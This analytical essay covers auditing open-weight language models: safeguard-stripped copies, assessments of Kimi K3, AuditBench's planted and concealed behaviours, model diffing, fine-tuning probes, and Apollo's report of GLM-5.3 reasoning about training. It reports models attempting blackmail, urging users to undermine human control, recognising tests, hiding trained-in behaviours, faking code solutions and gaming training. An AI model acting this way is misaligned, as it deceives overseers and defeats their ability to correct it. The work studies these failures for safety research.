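### Modified copies

Critics object that an audit examines the published version of an open model, while the people most likely to cause harm will use a modified one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them take more work.

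In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, reported on a pilot in which it asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave meaningful help, although the testers did not try to trick the models. Two of the models were copies that other people had stripped of their safeguards and posted on well-known model-sharing sites. One of these complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them.

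Two modified models are a small sample, and a model that complies may still give poor instructions. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. But the result agrees with what Wallace and colleagues found when they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. One of the two safest models in the pilot was open-weight. That is useful to a company that plans to run the model unaltered, but it is almost no evidence of what a terrorist could get from a copy with its safeguards removed.

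Auditors can also test modified copies of a model, which is much easier when the weights are published. They can download versions already in circulation, as Tech Against Terrorism did, or make their own. A model stripped of its safeguards will comply with nearly any request, so auditors measure how much it could help someone do harm, not how often it refuses. OpenAI's worst-case study was a test of this kind, and SecureBio's part in it shows that a developer can let outsiders test a modified version before release.

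Such tests are expensive to do thoroughly. Removing a model's refusals takes relatively little effort, but raising its abilities in a dangerous field takes data, expertise and computing power. OpenAI used its own unpublished training software and assumed a budget that few independent auditors have. It also kept the modified weights private, for good reason, so most outsiders cannot check its results directly. They could try to repeat the work from the published weights, but they would have to create and secure a dangerous model of their own.

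A thorough test still covers only the modifications that the testers thought of and could afford. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result. Someone with few resources could then modify that model further, a possibility OpenAI's study did not consider. The August 2025 estimate also shows only roughly what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss at that time. Because training methods improve, an attacker today may be able to do more with the same weights, so auditors would need to repeat the test periodically.

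The results for gpt-oss were reassuring mainly because the model was not capable enough to reach OpenAI's threshold, however the team trained it. OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, open-weight models would have reached the same level by about the middle of 2026. If a copy of such a model, stripped of its safeguards, could help a novice make a biological weapon, more refusal training would not solve the problem. The developer would have to train a new model without the dangerous knowledge, if that is possible, or keep the weights private.

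## Kimi K3: a government assessment and a small private audit

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, sold access to its language model Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. During that time, outsiders could not yet download K3, but they could test it while Moonshot could still change it. OpenAI could have released gpt-oss-20b in the same way.

### Eleven days in July

The service opened on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by the 27th. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 17 July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of earlier models, and said it would test K3 once the weights were out. But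 on 23 July, without waiting for the weights, AISI and CAISI, the American agency that had tested DeepSeek's models, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Moonshot released the weights four days later, on the date it had promised (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). There is no sign that the assessment changed the date or the model. The agencies made no recommendation about the release, and their main finding, that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, gave Moonshot little reason to delay. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to hurry, because other companies could run K3 on their own machines once the weights were public. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

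### What the agencies measured

The assessment covered only K3's ability to attack computer systems. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the software Chrome uses to run code in web pages. It scores how far the model gets towards an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine.

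K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. TechInformed describes it as running from reconnaissance through password theft to the removal of data. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. One success in ten attempts is compatible with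 a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. As in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their filters switched off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. The difference in usefulness to a criminal between K3 and the public version of a stronger American model may therefore be smaller than the difference in their scores.

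### An attack with no defenders

Nobody was defending the simulated network. Actions that would normally set off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route to the data. So K3's one success doesn't show how often it could break into a company that watches its network. Even a small chance of discovery at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose that defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps. An attack that would otherwise succeed would escape notice with probability

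0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or about one time in five. Discovery would probably spoil later attempts as well, whereas K3 could fail nine times in the simulation without consequences.

Many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, though. The agencies conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone tells it to and gives it access to the network. If it succeeds one time in ten, an attacker who tried seven such networks would have about an even chance of succeeding against at least one.

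The agencies ran only some of their usual tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" without explaining further. K3's overall hacking score is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the other models' scores. This was still true when the agencies updated the page on 12 August, two weeks after the weights came out. An evaluator who tests a model before its weights are public can influence the release, but may have less access than anyone will have a few days later.

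Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro. The company's launch post of 24 October, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), explains how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Nobody has shown that the July assessment prompted this. The model still had a lot of hacking ability after the reduction. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Writing a new exploit and working through a network are different skills, so a developer can reduce the first and leave the second largely intact.

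### One auditor and two versions of K3

On 10 August, two weeks after the weights came out, Anzen Research published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, whose only named author is Agarwal (2026). The audit covered what the agencies had left out, examining how K3 tends to behave rather than how well it can hack. Some tests gave the model, acting as an office assistant, an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die. Others measured whether it lies under pressure, tries to talk users into harmful things, and refuses the requests it should.

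Agarwal tested K3 in two configurations. One was Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and K3 reasoning before it answered. The other was a copy of the official weights run by Together, an American hosting company, with no filter and the reasoning switched off. Agarwal ran each blackmail, leaking or death scenario 100 times in each configuration. The honesty test had 1,000 questions, the persuasion test 600, and the refusal test 250 harmless and 250 unsafe prompts. Other AI models graded the answers.

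| Measure | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Together's copy, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted blackmail | 4% | 22–26%, depending on the grader |
| Honesty score (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

K3 never leaked documents or let the person die. It resisted a fixed set of 313 jailbreak prompts about as well as GPT-4o did. But it had attempted the agencies' hacking tasks without objection, so how readily it refuses seems to depend on the kind of task.

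The difference in blackmail is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to establish because Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting at once. The filter clearly explains the refusals of harmless prompts, since Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of them. Agarwal attributes the fall in honesty to the missing reasoning, which is plausible, but the other changes could also have caused it. Separating these effects would require testing four configurations, with reasoning on and off, each with and without a filter.

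Reasoning on with no filter, one of the two missing combinations, is probably the most important of the four. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, the model "always has thinking enabled", so most people who run a downloaded copy will have the reasoning but not Moonshot's filter. The always-on design also means that Together's software either overrode that design or did not fully switch the reasoning off.

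K3 often wrote that it was taking a test. Agarwal read 100 of its transcripts and found such a statement in every one. K3 gave the exact name of the published test in 42 of them and mentioned Anthropic, which had devised the test, in 53. On Together's copy it made such statements in 91% of the blackmail runs and still attempted blackmail in about a quarter, so recognising a test did not make it behave well. Its behaviour in a scenario it recognises, good or bad, is not a reliable guide to what it would do in a real office. Small auditors rely heavily on published tests because they can't afford to build their own, and published tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

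Agarwal acknowledges several other limits. Every test was a single exchange, without tools, at the services' default settings. The results from Moonshot's service are a lower bound on misbehaviour, and neither configuration shows the worst K3 could do. Agarwal published most of the logs, but not K3's individual answers to the questions about biology and computer security. Moonshot had four days to respond before publication and did not reply in that time.

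Although the audit was of a Chinese model, Agarwal also used OpenAI's models to grade answers and for comparison. After questions from a biology test passed through the account, OpenAI revoked its access for "prohibitive biological use". The revocation does not seem to have spoiled any results, but it shows that auditors of open models still depend on closed developers if they need closed models as graders. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a promise not to penalise good-faith researchers, which would have to cover this kind of use too.

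### Which K3 did the auditor test?

The host's filter explains part of the difference between Agarwal's two sets of results, as with DeepSeek's app. Hosts may also add hidden instructions, set how long the model reasons, or compress the weights to save money. Willison reports that seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, by the day the weights came out. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, has started an index comparing the accuracy of the same open-weight model at different hosts.

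A July study of three other open-weight models, Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), avoided some of the confusion in scoring by leaving out prompts that the host blocked before they reached the model and reporting those blocks separately. If Agarwal had done the same for Moonshot's service, the 70% refusal rate for harmless prompts would have been far lower.

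Auditors who download the weights can identify exactly what they tested by publishing a hash of each file, using the kind of exact-match hash LAION used for images. With the standard method, SHA-256, changing even one weight produces a different hash. Anyone who later downloads K3 can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the audit applies to their copy. If any hash differs, their copy is not identical to the one audited, though the audit may still be informative.

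A hash identifies only the files, so the auditor still has to record the software, the settings, any added instructions and any filter. A customer can't use a hash to check a remote service, because the customer never receives the files. Agarwal recorded the model names that the services returned, but had to trust the hosts to report them accurately. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the K3 the government agencies tested was identical to the one Moonshot released, because the agencies published their assessment before the weights were public.

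K3's licence may make it easier to pass on a warning to companies that host the model. A company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to K3 if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Moonshot should therefore know who its biggest commercial hosts are. But it can't know who is running K3 internally, because the licence doesn't require an agreement for that use.

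### What it costs to run K3

To run a model, its user must load the weights into the memory of specialised chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them in a 4-bit format. The memory required is about

2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes.

The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model probably use more bits. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to process each token (a word or piece of a word). This reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

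Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips, each of which has 288 gigabytes of memory. Six of these chips would be just enough to hold the weights, and the usual server of eight leaves room for the conversation. Nvidia's older H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so K3 would need twelve of them, which in practice means two servers. A volunteer project called QuantTrio has compressed most of the model to 2.5 bits per weight. The compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, needs about 0.9 terabytes and runs on a single server with eight H200s. This version is much cheaper to test, but it has a different hash, and its refusals may not match those of the original.

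Rental prices vary a lot by supplier and contract. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. The hourly price is ten times what Seger and colleagues quoted for the largest Llama 2 model. A researcher who wants to study K3's internal activity needs such a machine, because hosting companies normally return only the model's output.

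Fine-tuning can cost much more. A common way to retrain all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which for K3 comes to 45 terabytes, or 156 B300 chips. That would take twenty servers, which at the same price would cost $800 an hour. Cheaper methods leave the original weights alone and train a small addition, which is often enough to remove a model's refusals. Most independent auditors would not have the resources to run a worst-case test on K3 like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

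Asking K3 questions costs very little by comparison. Moonshot and most other hosts charge $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Agarwal's inventory lists about 19,600 test items for K3, apparently counting repeats. If each used 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the bill was

(9.8 × $3) + (19.6 × $15) ≈ $320.

Long reasoning could multiply this cost several times, and the figure excludes grading and the comparison models. Still, adding the two missing configurations would probably have cost less than paying an auditor for a few days.

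### Who can afford to look

For the government agencies too, computing time was probably a minor expense. According to AISI, one full-length attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten attempts with either model cost less than $1,000. The expensive part is employing experts to build a realistic network that models have not seen before. Few private evaluators have funding comparable to the agencies'. Britain gave AISI's forerunner £100 million in 2023, and in 2024 the US Congress allowed CAISI's forerunner up to $10 million.

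Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, is one of the better-funded exceptions and says it has raised $40 million. In spring 2025, it and AISI ran a month-long public contest to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than ten cents per attempt. That is cheap for so much testing, though it excludes the cost of running the models and checking the results.

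Non-profits and universities have much less. The Stanford Internet Observatory had eight people when it began to break up, and Agarwal may have worked alone. Some academics can apply for time on shared public computers, such as through the National AI Research Resource, which the US government started as a pilot in 2024. This could make a month on K3 affordable. But applications take time, so a shared computer suits a planned research project better than a test that must finish within eleven days of a launch.

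AI agents are taking over some of the skilled work of auditing. For Ubicloud's study, the contractor Superagent.sh had an agent invent attacks, try them and adapt when they failed. On standard tests, Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, had scored 93.8 out of 100, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.8. But the agent's attacks succeeded 27 times out of 64 against K2.6 and 6 times out of 60 against Claude. In many of the open models' failures, the model properly refused in its visible answer but included the secret or dangerous information in its written reasoning. K3 also returns its reasoning, so its auditors should check it for such leaks.

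These numbers are small, and the agent chose different attacks for each model. Ubicloud, a cloud company, suggests that much of Claude's advantage comes from the protective layers around it rather than the model itself. Even so, the agent carried out an adaptive search that was, until recently, a job for a team of specialists.

Small groups also have less access to the closed models they might want for comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI and AISI avoided this problem because they could test American models with the filters off.

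### The models nobody checks

K3 had a government assessment before its weights were public and a private audit two weeks after, which is unusual attention for an open model. AISI says it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its July study because they were candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes another project, which monitors well-known families such as GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. It makes sense to start with the models that can do the most damage or have the most users, but a less capable model can still give bad medical advice or follow instructions hidden in an email.

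There seems to be no public count of independently audited open models. Ubicloud wrote in July that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist", but it was promoting its own study, and Agarwal cites an earlier independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, so a few did exist. Closed developers are not always much better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

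A public tracker that tests many models in the same way could spread the attention more widely. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reports on one linked with the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In its tests, leading models differed widely in how they behaved as autonomous agents, and the open-weight models did worst. This agrees with SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2, though filters may again explain part of the gap.

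Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and Gray Swan's users include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Those ties are a reason to publish the tests so that developers of open models can repeat them, though they don't make the result wrong. The tracker also focuses on leading models, so someone who picks a lesser-known model, or QuantTrio's compressed copy of K3, will probably find no independent test of the file they plan to run.

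## AuditBench: does access to weights help auditors find hidden behaviour?

Agarwal's audit of K3 found some bad behaviour, but nobody knows how much it missed, because there is no list of K3's real flaws to check the audit against. The same is true of any ordinary model. To measure how well an auditing method works, researchers have to plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it.

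Researchers first tested this kind of auditing with human auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions one exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such exercises need skilled people with time to spare, who can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed, and gives it 56 models to examine. Several of the AuditBench researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the team has published the 56 models, the investigator and the tools, so others can repeat the work.

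### Planting a behaviour and teaching a model to hide it

AuditBench uses copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each copy has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives nothing but praise to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy.

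AuditBench planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved as intended, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained the others on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way. These models picked up the behaviour from the descriptions alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that at this stage the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript-trained models to about 9%. A model that confesses when asked is a weak test of an auditor, so the team trained all the models not to confess, using two methods. The milder method used replies with the confessions edited out. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Both included conversations that demonstrated the planted behaviour, so that the models would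 keep it while learning to hide it. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them make 56 models.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can talk to the model under examination and give it instructions, and in most trials it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and another AI model decides whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

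This scoring is generous, because a company would have little use for an audit that listed ten possible problems when only one was real. Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator knows this. The success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### What the tools do

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. Chat services normally add the markers themselves. An auditor who controls the whole text can do three things that an ordinary user can't:

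- Write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which can push it past its usual denial.
- End the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model invents something a user might say.
- Leave out the markers altogether and have the model continue a piece of plain text, as if it were finishing a document.

All three can reveal material that the model has learned to keep out of its replies. The team tested each in a simple form, where the investigator had to think of its own inputs, and in a batch form. In the batch form, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the tool runs them all, and the investigator reads the results.

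| Investigator's tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three techniques, simple form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain-text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
| Invented user messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, in batches | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

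Each figure is based on 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours, so small differences between tools are weak evidence that one is better than another. The advantage of the three batch tools over ordinary chat, however, is much too large to dismiss.

Steering, one of the white-box tools, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push the model in some direction. AuditBench tried one pattern for honesty and another derived from prompts that tend to elicit confessions. Other tools only read the activity. A logit lens shows which words the model favours partway through its calculation. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into components that people can label, such as "AI governance". An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe the activity in words.

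The white-box tools did best on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, where they found the behaviour in an average of 46.9% of runs, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models with the same concealment training. On the two groups with the stronger concealment training, they did worse than ordinary chat by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

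The batch tools also succeeded mostly on the document-trained models. Plain-text continuation found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with milder concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment training. Since the four groups are equal in size, its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the transcript-trained models. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own strange behaviour tends to write more of the same when asked to continue a document. Few developers train a flaw into a model that way, so the tool may do less well on flaws that occur naturally.

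The hardest group was the transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse there than ordinary chat, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles the flawed models that auditors will meet in practice. If it is this one, none of these tools would help much, whether or not they need access to the weights.

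### Finding evidence and using it

Surprisingly, the simple techniques added nothing, even though batch versions of the same techniques added so much. Part of the reason is that the investigator hardly used the simple versions. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

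A tool may produce good evidence when researchers test it on its own, yet still not help the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

Extra evidence can also mislead investigators. Petri holds many long conversations with a model and reports the strangest ones, but its standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage. Investigators who read its reports asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them went on to test ideas from the reports, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Petri did help with some behaviours. Successful runs rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that gives way to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for a model concerned with animal welfare. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

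Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but failed to see what it meant. One model faked its solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

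A more capable investigator or a person might do better on all three counts. Similarly, in the study of Chromium's code reviews, reviewers with experience of security fixes seemed to help where extra reviewers did not.

An AI investigator can at least try again cheaply. Ordinary chat exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 run out of 16. If that were the true rate, the chance of at least one success in 16 new runs would be

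1 − (15/16)¹⁶ ≈ 0.64.

The auditor would then have up to 160 guesses and no sign of which one was right. Someone would have to test them, much as curl's maintainers have to check many plausible bug reports. Testing a guess about a model should usually be easier than checking a bug report, though, because it's clear how to test a specific guess, and another agent could run the test.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

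The results weaken the case that white-box access alone will make auditors much better. But the comparison favoured the batch tools in several ways, so the results don't show that weights are of little use.

Most of the white-box tools gave the investigator readings from 50 fixed, general prompts. If a reading suggested something about regulation, the investigator could not get a new one from a conversation about regulation. The investigator could give the batch tools hints and run them again, but the white-box tools had no batch version. The black-box techniques were no better than ordinary chat until they had a batch version.

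The team also refined its tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the final results. All 12 had the milder concealment training, so the tools may look somewhat better on the easier groups than they would on unfamiliar models.

The tests also left out fine-tuning, although Casper and colleagues had given it as a main reason for wanting weights.

White-box tools also take more preparation. The team could use sparse autoencoders on Llama only because the company Goodfire had already trained and published a set for that model. The raw output was still too long and noisy for the investigator, so the team had to build several stages of filtering. An auditor who downloads a new model on its release day has the weights but not the autoencoders or the filters.

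### Is the best black-box tool really black-box?

All three winning techniques need more control than the ordinary chat tools, which Sheshadri and colleagues describe as similar to what most commercial services offer. This is true even though they class the three batch tools as black-box, the kind of access a customer of a closed model has. An auditor limited to ordinary chat would have been in the same position as the investigator that found 35.5% of the behaviours.

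Ordinary chat might do better in batches. The batch tools combined unusual inputs with a large number of prompts, and AuditBench did not test a large number of ordinary prompts written in the same way. Petri comes closest to such a test, but its scenarios were meant to find other things. So the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from control over the text and how much from asking more questions.

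A closed developer could give auditors full control of the text without giving them the weights. But it has a reason not to give everybody that control, because choosing the opening words of a reply is also a well-known way to get round a model's refusals. An outside auditor would therefore have to ask for it, and the developer could refuse or withdraw it later. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use all three techniques without asking. On this evidence, published weights may help auditors find hidden behaviour mainly by giving them complete control over what goes into the model, and secondarily by letting them see its internals.

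### How much access should an auditor have?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that it is the minimum an auditor should get. They agree that the minimum won't always be enough, so the two positions are compatible. The papers differ more over what to expect beyond that minimum.

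According to Cen and Alur, training data, training methods and a model's design can all reveal warning signs, but only the trained model can settle how the finished system behaves, because the same data and methods can produce models that behave differently. They liken black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part. A crash test reveals few of the manufacturer's secrets, and the same test works on cars with different engines. It can also cover situations that haven't yet happened on the road. But it doesn't show what the designers intended or whether they followed good practice.

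Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law that requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias. The auditor knows what to measure, such as whether the software selects men and women at similar rates. They treat the audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the software is fair, and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it. Sending in many applications and counting the results is a good way to answer a question like that, and looking inside the model may add little.

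AuditBench poses a different problem, because the investigator doesn't know what it is looking for. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 sets off a bad behaviour. An auditor who tries conversations at random would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, since

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The auditor would also have to recognise it among 3,000 transcripts. A tool that points to the right topic could save most of that work. For example, in the batch of invented user messages from the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

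Cen and Alur go too far when they call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. K3 often recognised Agarwal's tests, so its answers may not have matched what it would do in a real office. Their case for limited access also applies mainly to closed models. Once a developer has published the weights, examining them exposes no further secrets, and the only limits are the auditor's time and skill. An auditor with a week to study an open model would be sensible to start with large batches of generated prompts and then use white-box tools to investigate suspicious results.

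Sheshadri and colleagues also found a flaw they had not planted, which supports Casper and colleagues on the value of outside-the-box access. An AI grader scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. In the data for that training stage, on average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. An outsider with the weights could have noticed the error and perhaps guessed its cause, but confirming the cause and fixing it required access to the training data.

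### Comparing a model with its original

If auditors know which model a suspect model was fine-tuned from, they can also compare the two models' weights. People constantly fine-tune open models and publish the results, so anyone can often download both and subtract one set of weights from the other. The difference is every change the fine-tuning made to the weights.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a way of making sense of that difference. The difference between two tables of weights is itself a large table, and mathematicians can write any such table as a sum of simpler patterns in order of size:

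new weights − old weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers. Each pair defines a pattern, and σ is the pattern's strength. The method keeps only the strongest pattern, on the theory that a planted behaviour will be concentrated there. It did substantially better than earlier methods on AuditBench's document-trained models, but stayed close to the baseline on the transcript-trained models, on which most of the other tools had failed.

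It might work less well on natural flaws. AuditBench planted each behaviour with a training method that can change the weights only in a limited number of directions, so the training method itself caused some of the concentration. A flaw that arises gradually during a model's original training could be much more spread out, and there might be no earlier version without the flaw to subtract.

A second method in the same work compares the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each possible next word, then exaggerates the differences. This brings out words that the altered model has learned to suppress, and it worked about as well as comparing the weights. When the original isn't available, the auditor can use the altered model itself as the reference, with an added instruction to behave safely. The method is grey-box in Casper and colleagues' terms, because it needs probabilities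 that a chat window doesn't show, though the researchers call it black-box.

A company that wants to use an altered version of a well-known open model could compare it with the original to check what had changed before installing it. This wouldn't require the cooperation of the person who made the changes.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried the kind of access that AuditBench had left out. Their idea is that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has it. The auditor writes examples of a suspected behaviour and briefly trains the model on them, but allows only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights to change. The auditor then trains another copy with no such limit and compares the two:

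recovered share = score with limited training ÷ score with unlimited training.

Limited training should bring out most of a behaviour the model already had, but achieve much less if the behaviour is new to the model. The limit on the number of adjustable weights matters, because no model learns anything if it is too low and every model learns if it is too high.

To test this, Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody was checking their answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless counterparts, but a limited amount of training distinguished all five. It also separated seven AuditBench models from their original model, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviour but didn't match it exactly. Those seven were among the easier cases, because the team had chosen models whose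 behaviour was clearly visible before any training.

The method also worked on natural flaws. Other researchers had found, in a very large search of prompts, that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues allowed 5% of the trainable weights to change, they recovered 64% of the false claims about running code and no instances of the other two behaviours.

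An auditor who uses this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour. The method would therefore not have helped the AuditBench investigator that failed to connect programming formats with cheating. It could be a good way to check a list of guesses, though, which is the work that remains after using cheap AI investigators. The auditor also needs comparisons, either with similar models thought to be free of the behaviour or with other behaviours the model is thought not to have. Kane and colleagues have not yet tested the method against other tools in a realistic audit.

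Some developers of closed models already let customers fine-tune them through an online service. Kane and colleagues suggest that these services could add an option to limit which weights change. As with control over the text, auditors don't strictly need access to the weights for this, but without it they depend on the developer to provide the option.

### An unplanted behaviour in GLM-5.3

In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They had been reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, the successor to the Chinese model that CAISI and AISI had tested, and noticed reasoning about training that they had not been looking for. Developers often train models by rewarding some of their actions, which makes similar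 actions more likely in future. In some of the transcripts, GLM-5.3 reasoned that it might be in training, that a bad action could be rewarded and become a habit, and that it should choose with this in mind, although the tests had not mentioned training.

Højmark and Newman worry about this because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. It would behave well during training so that training didn't change its goals, then pursue them afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted, so the behaviour was not harmful in itself. They suspect the behaviour grew out of a habit of working out what would earn a reward.

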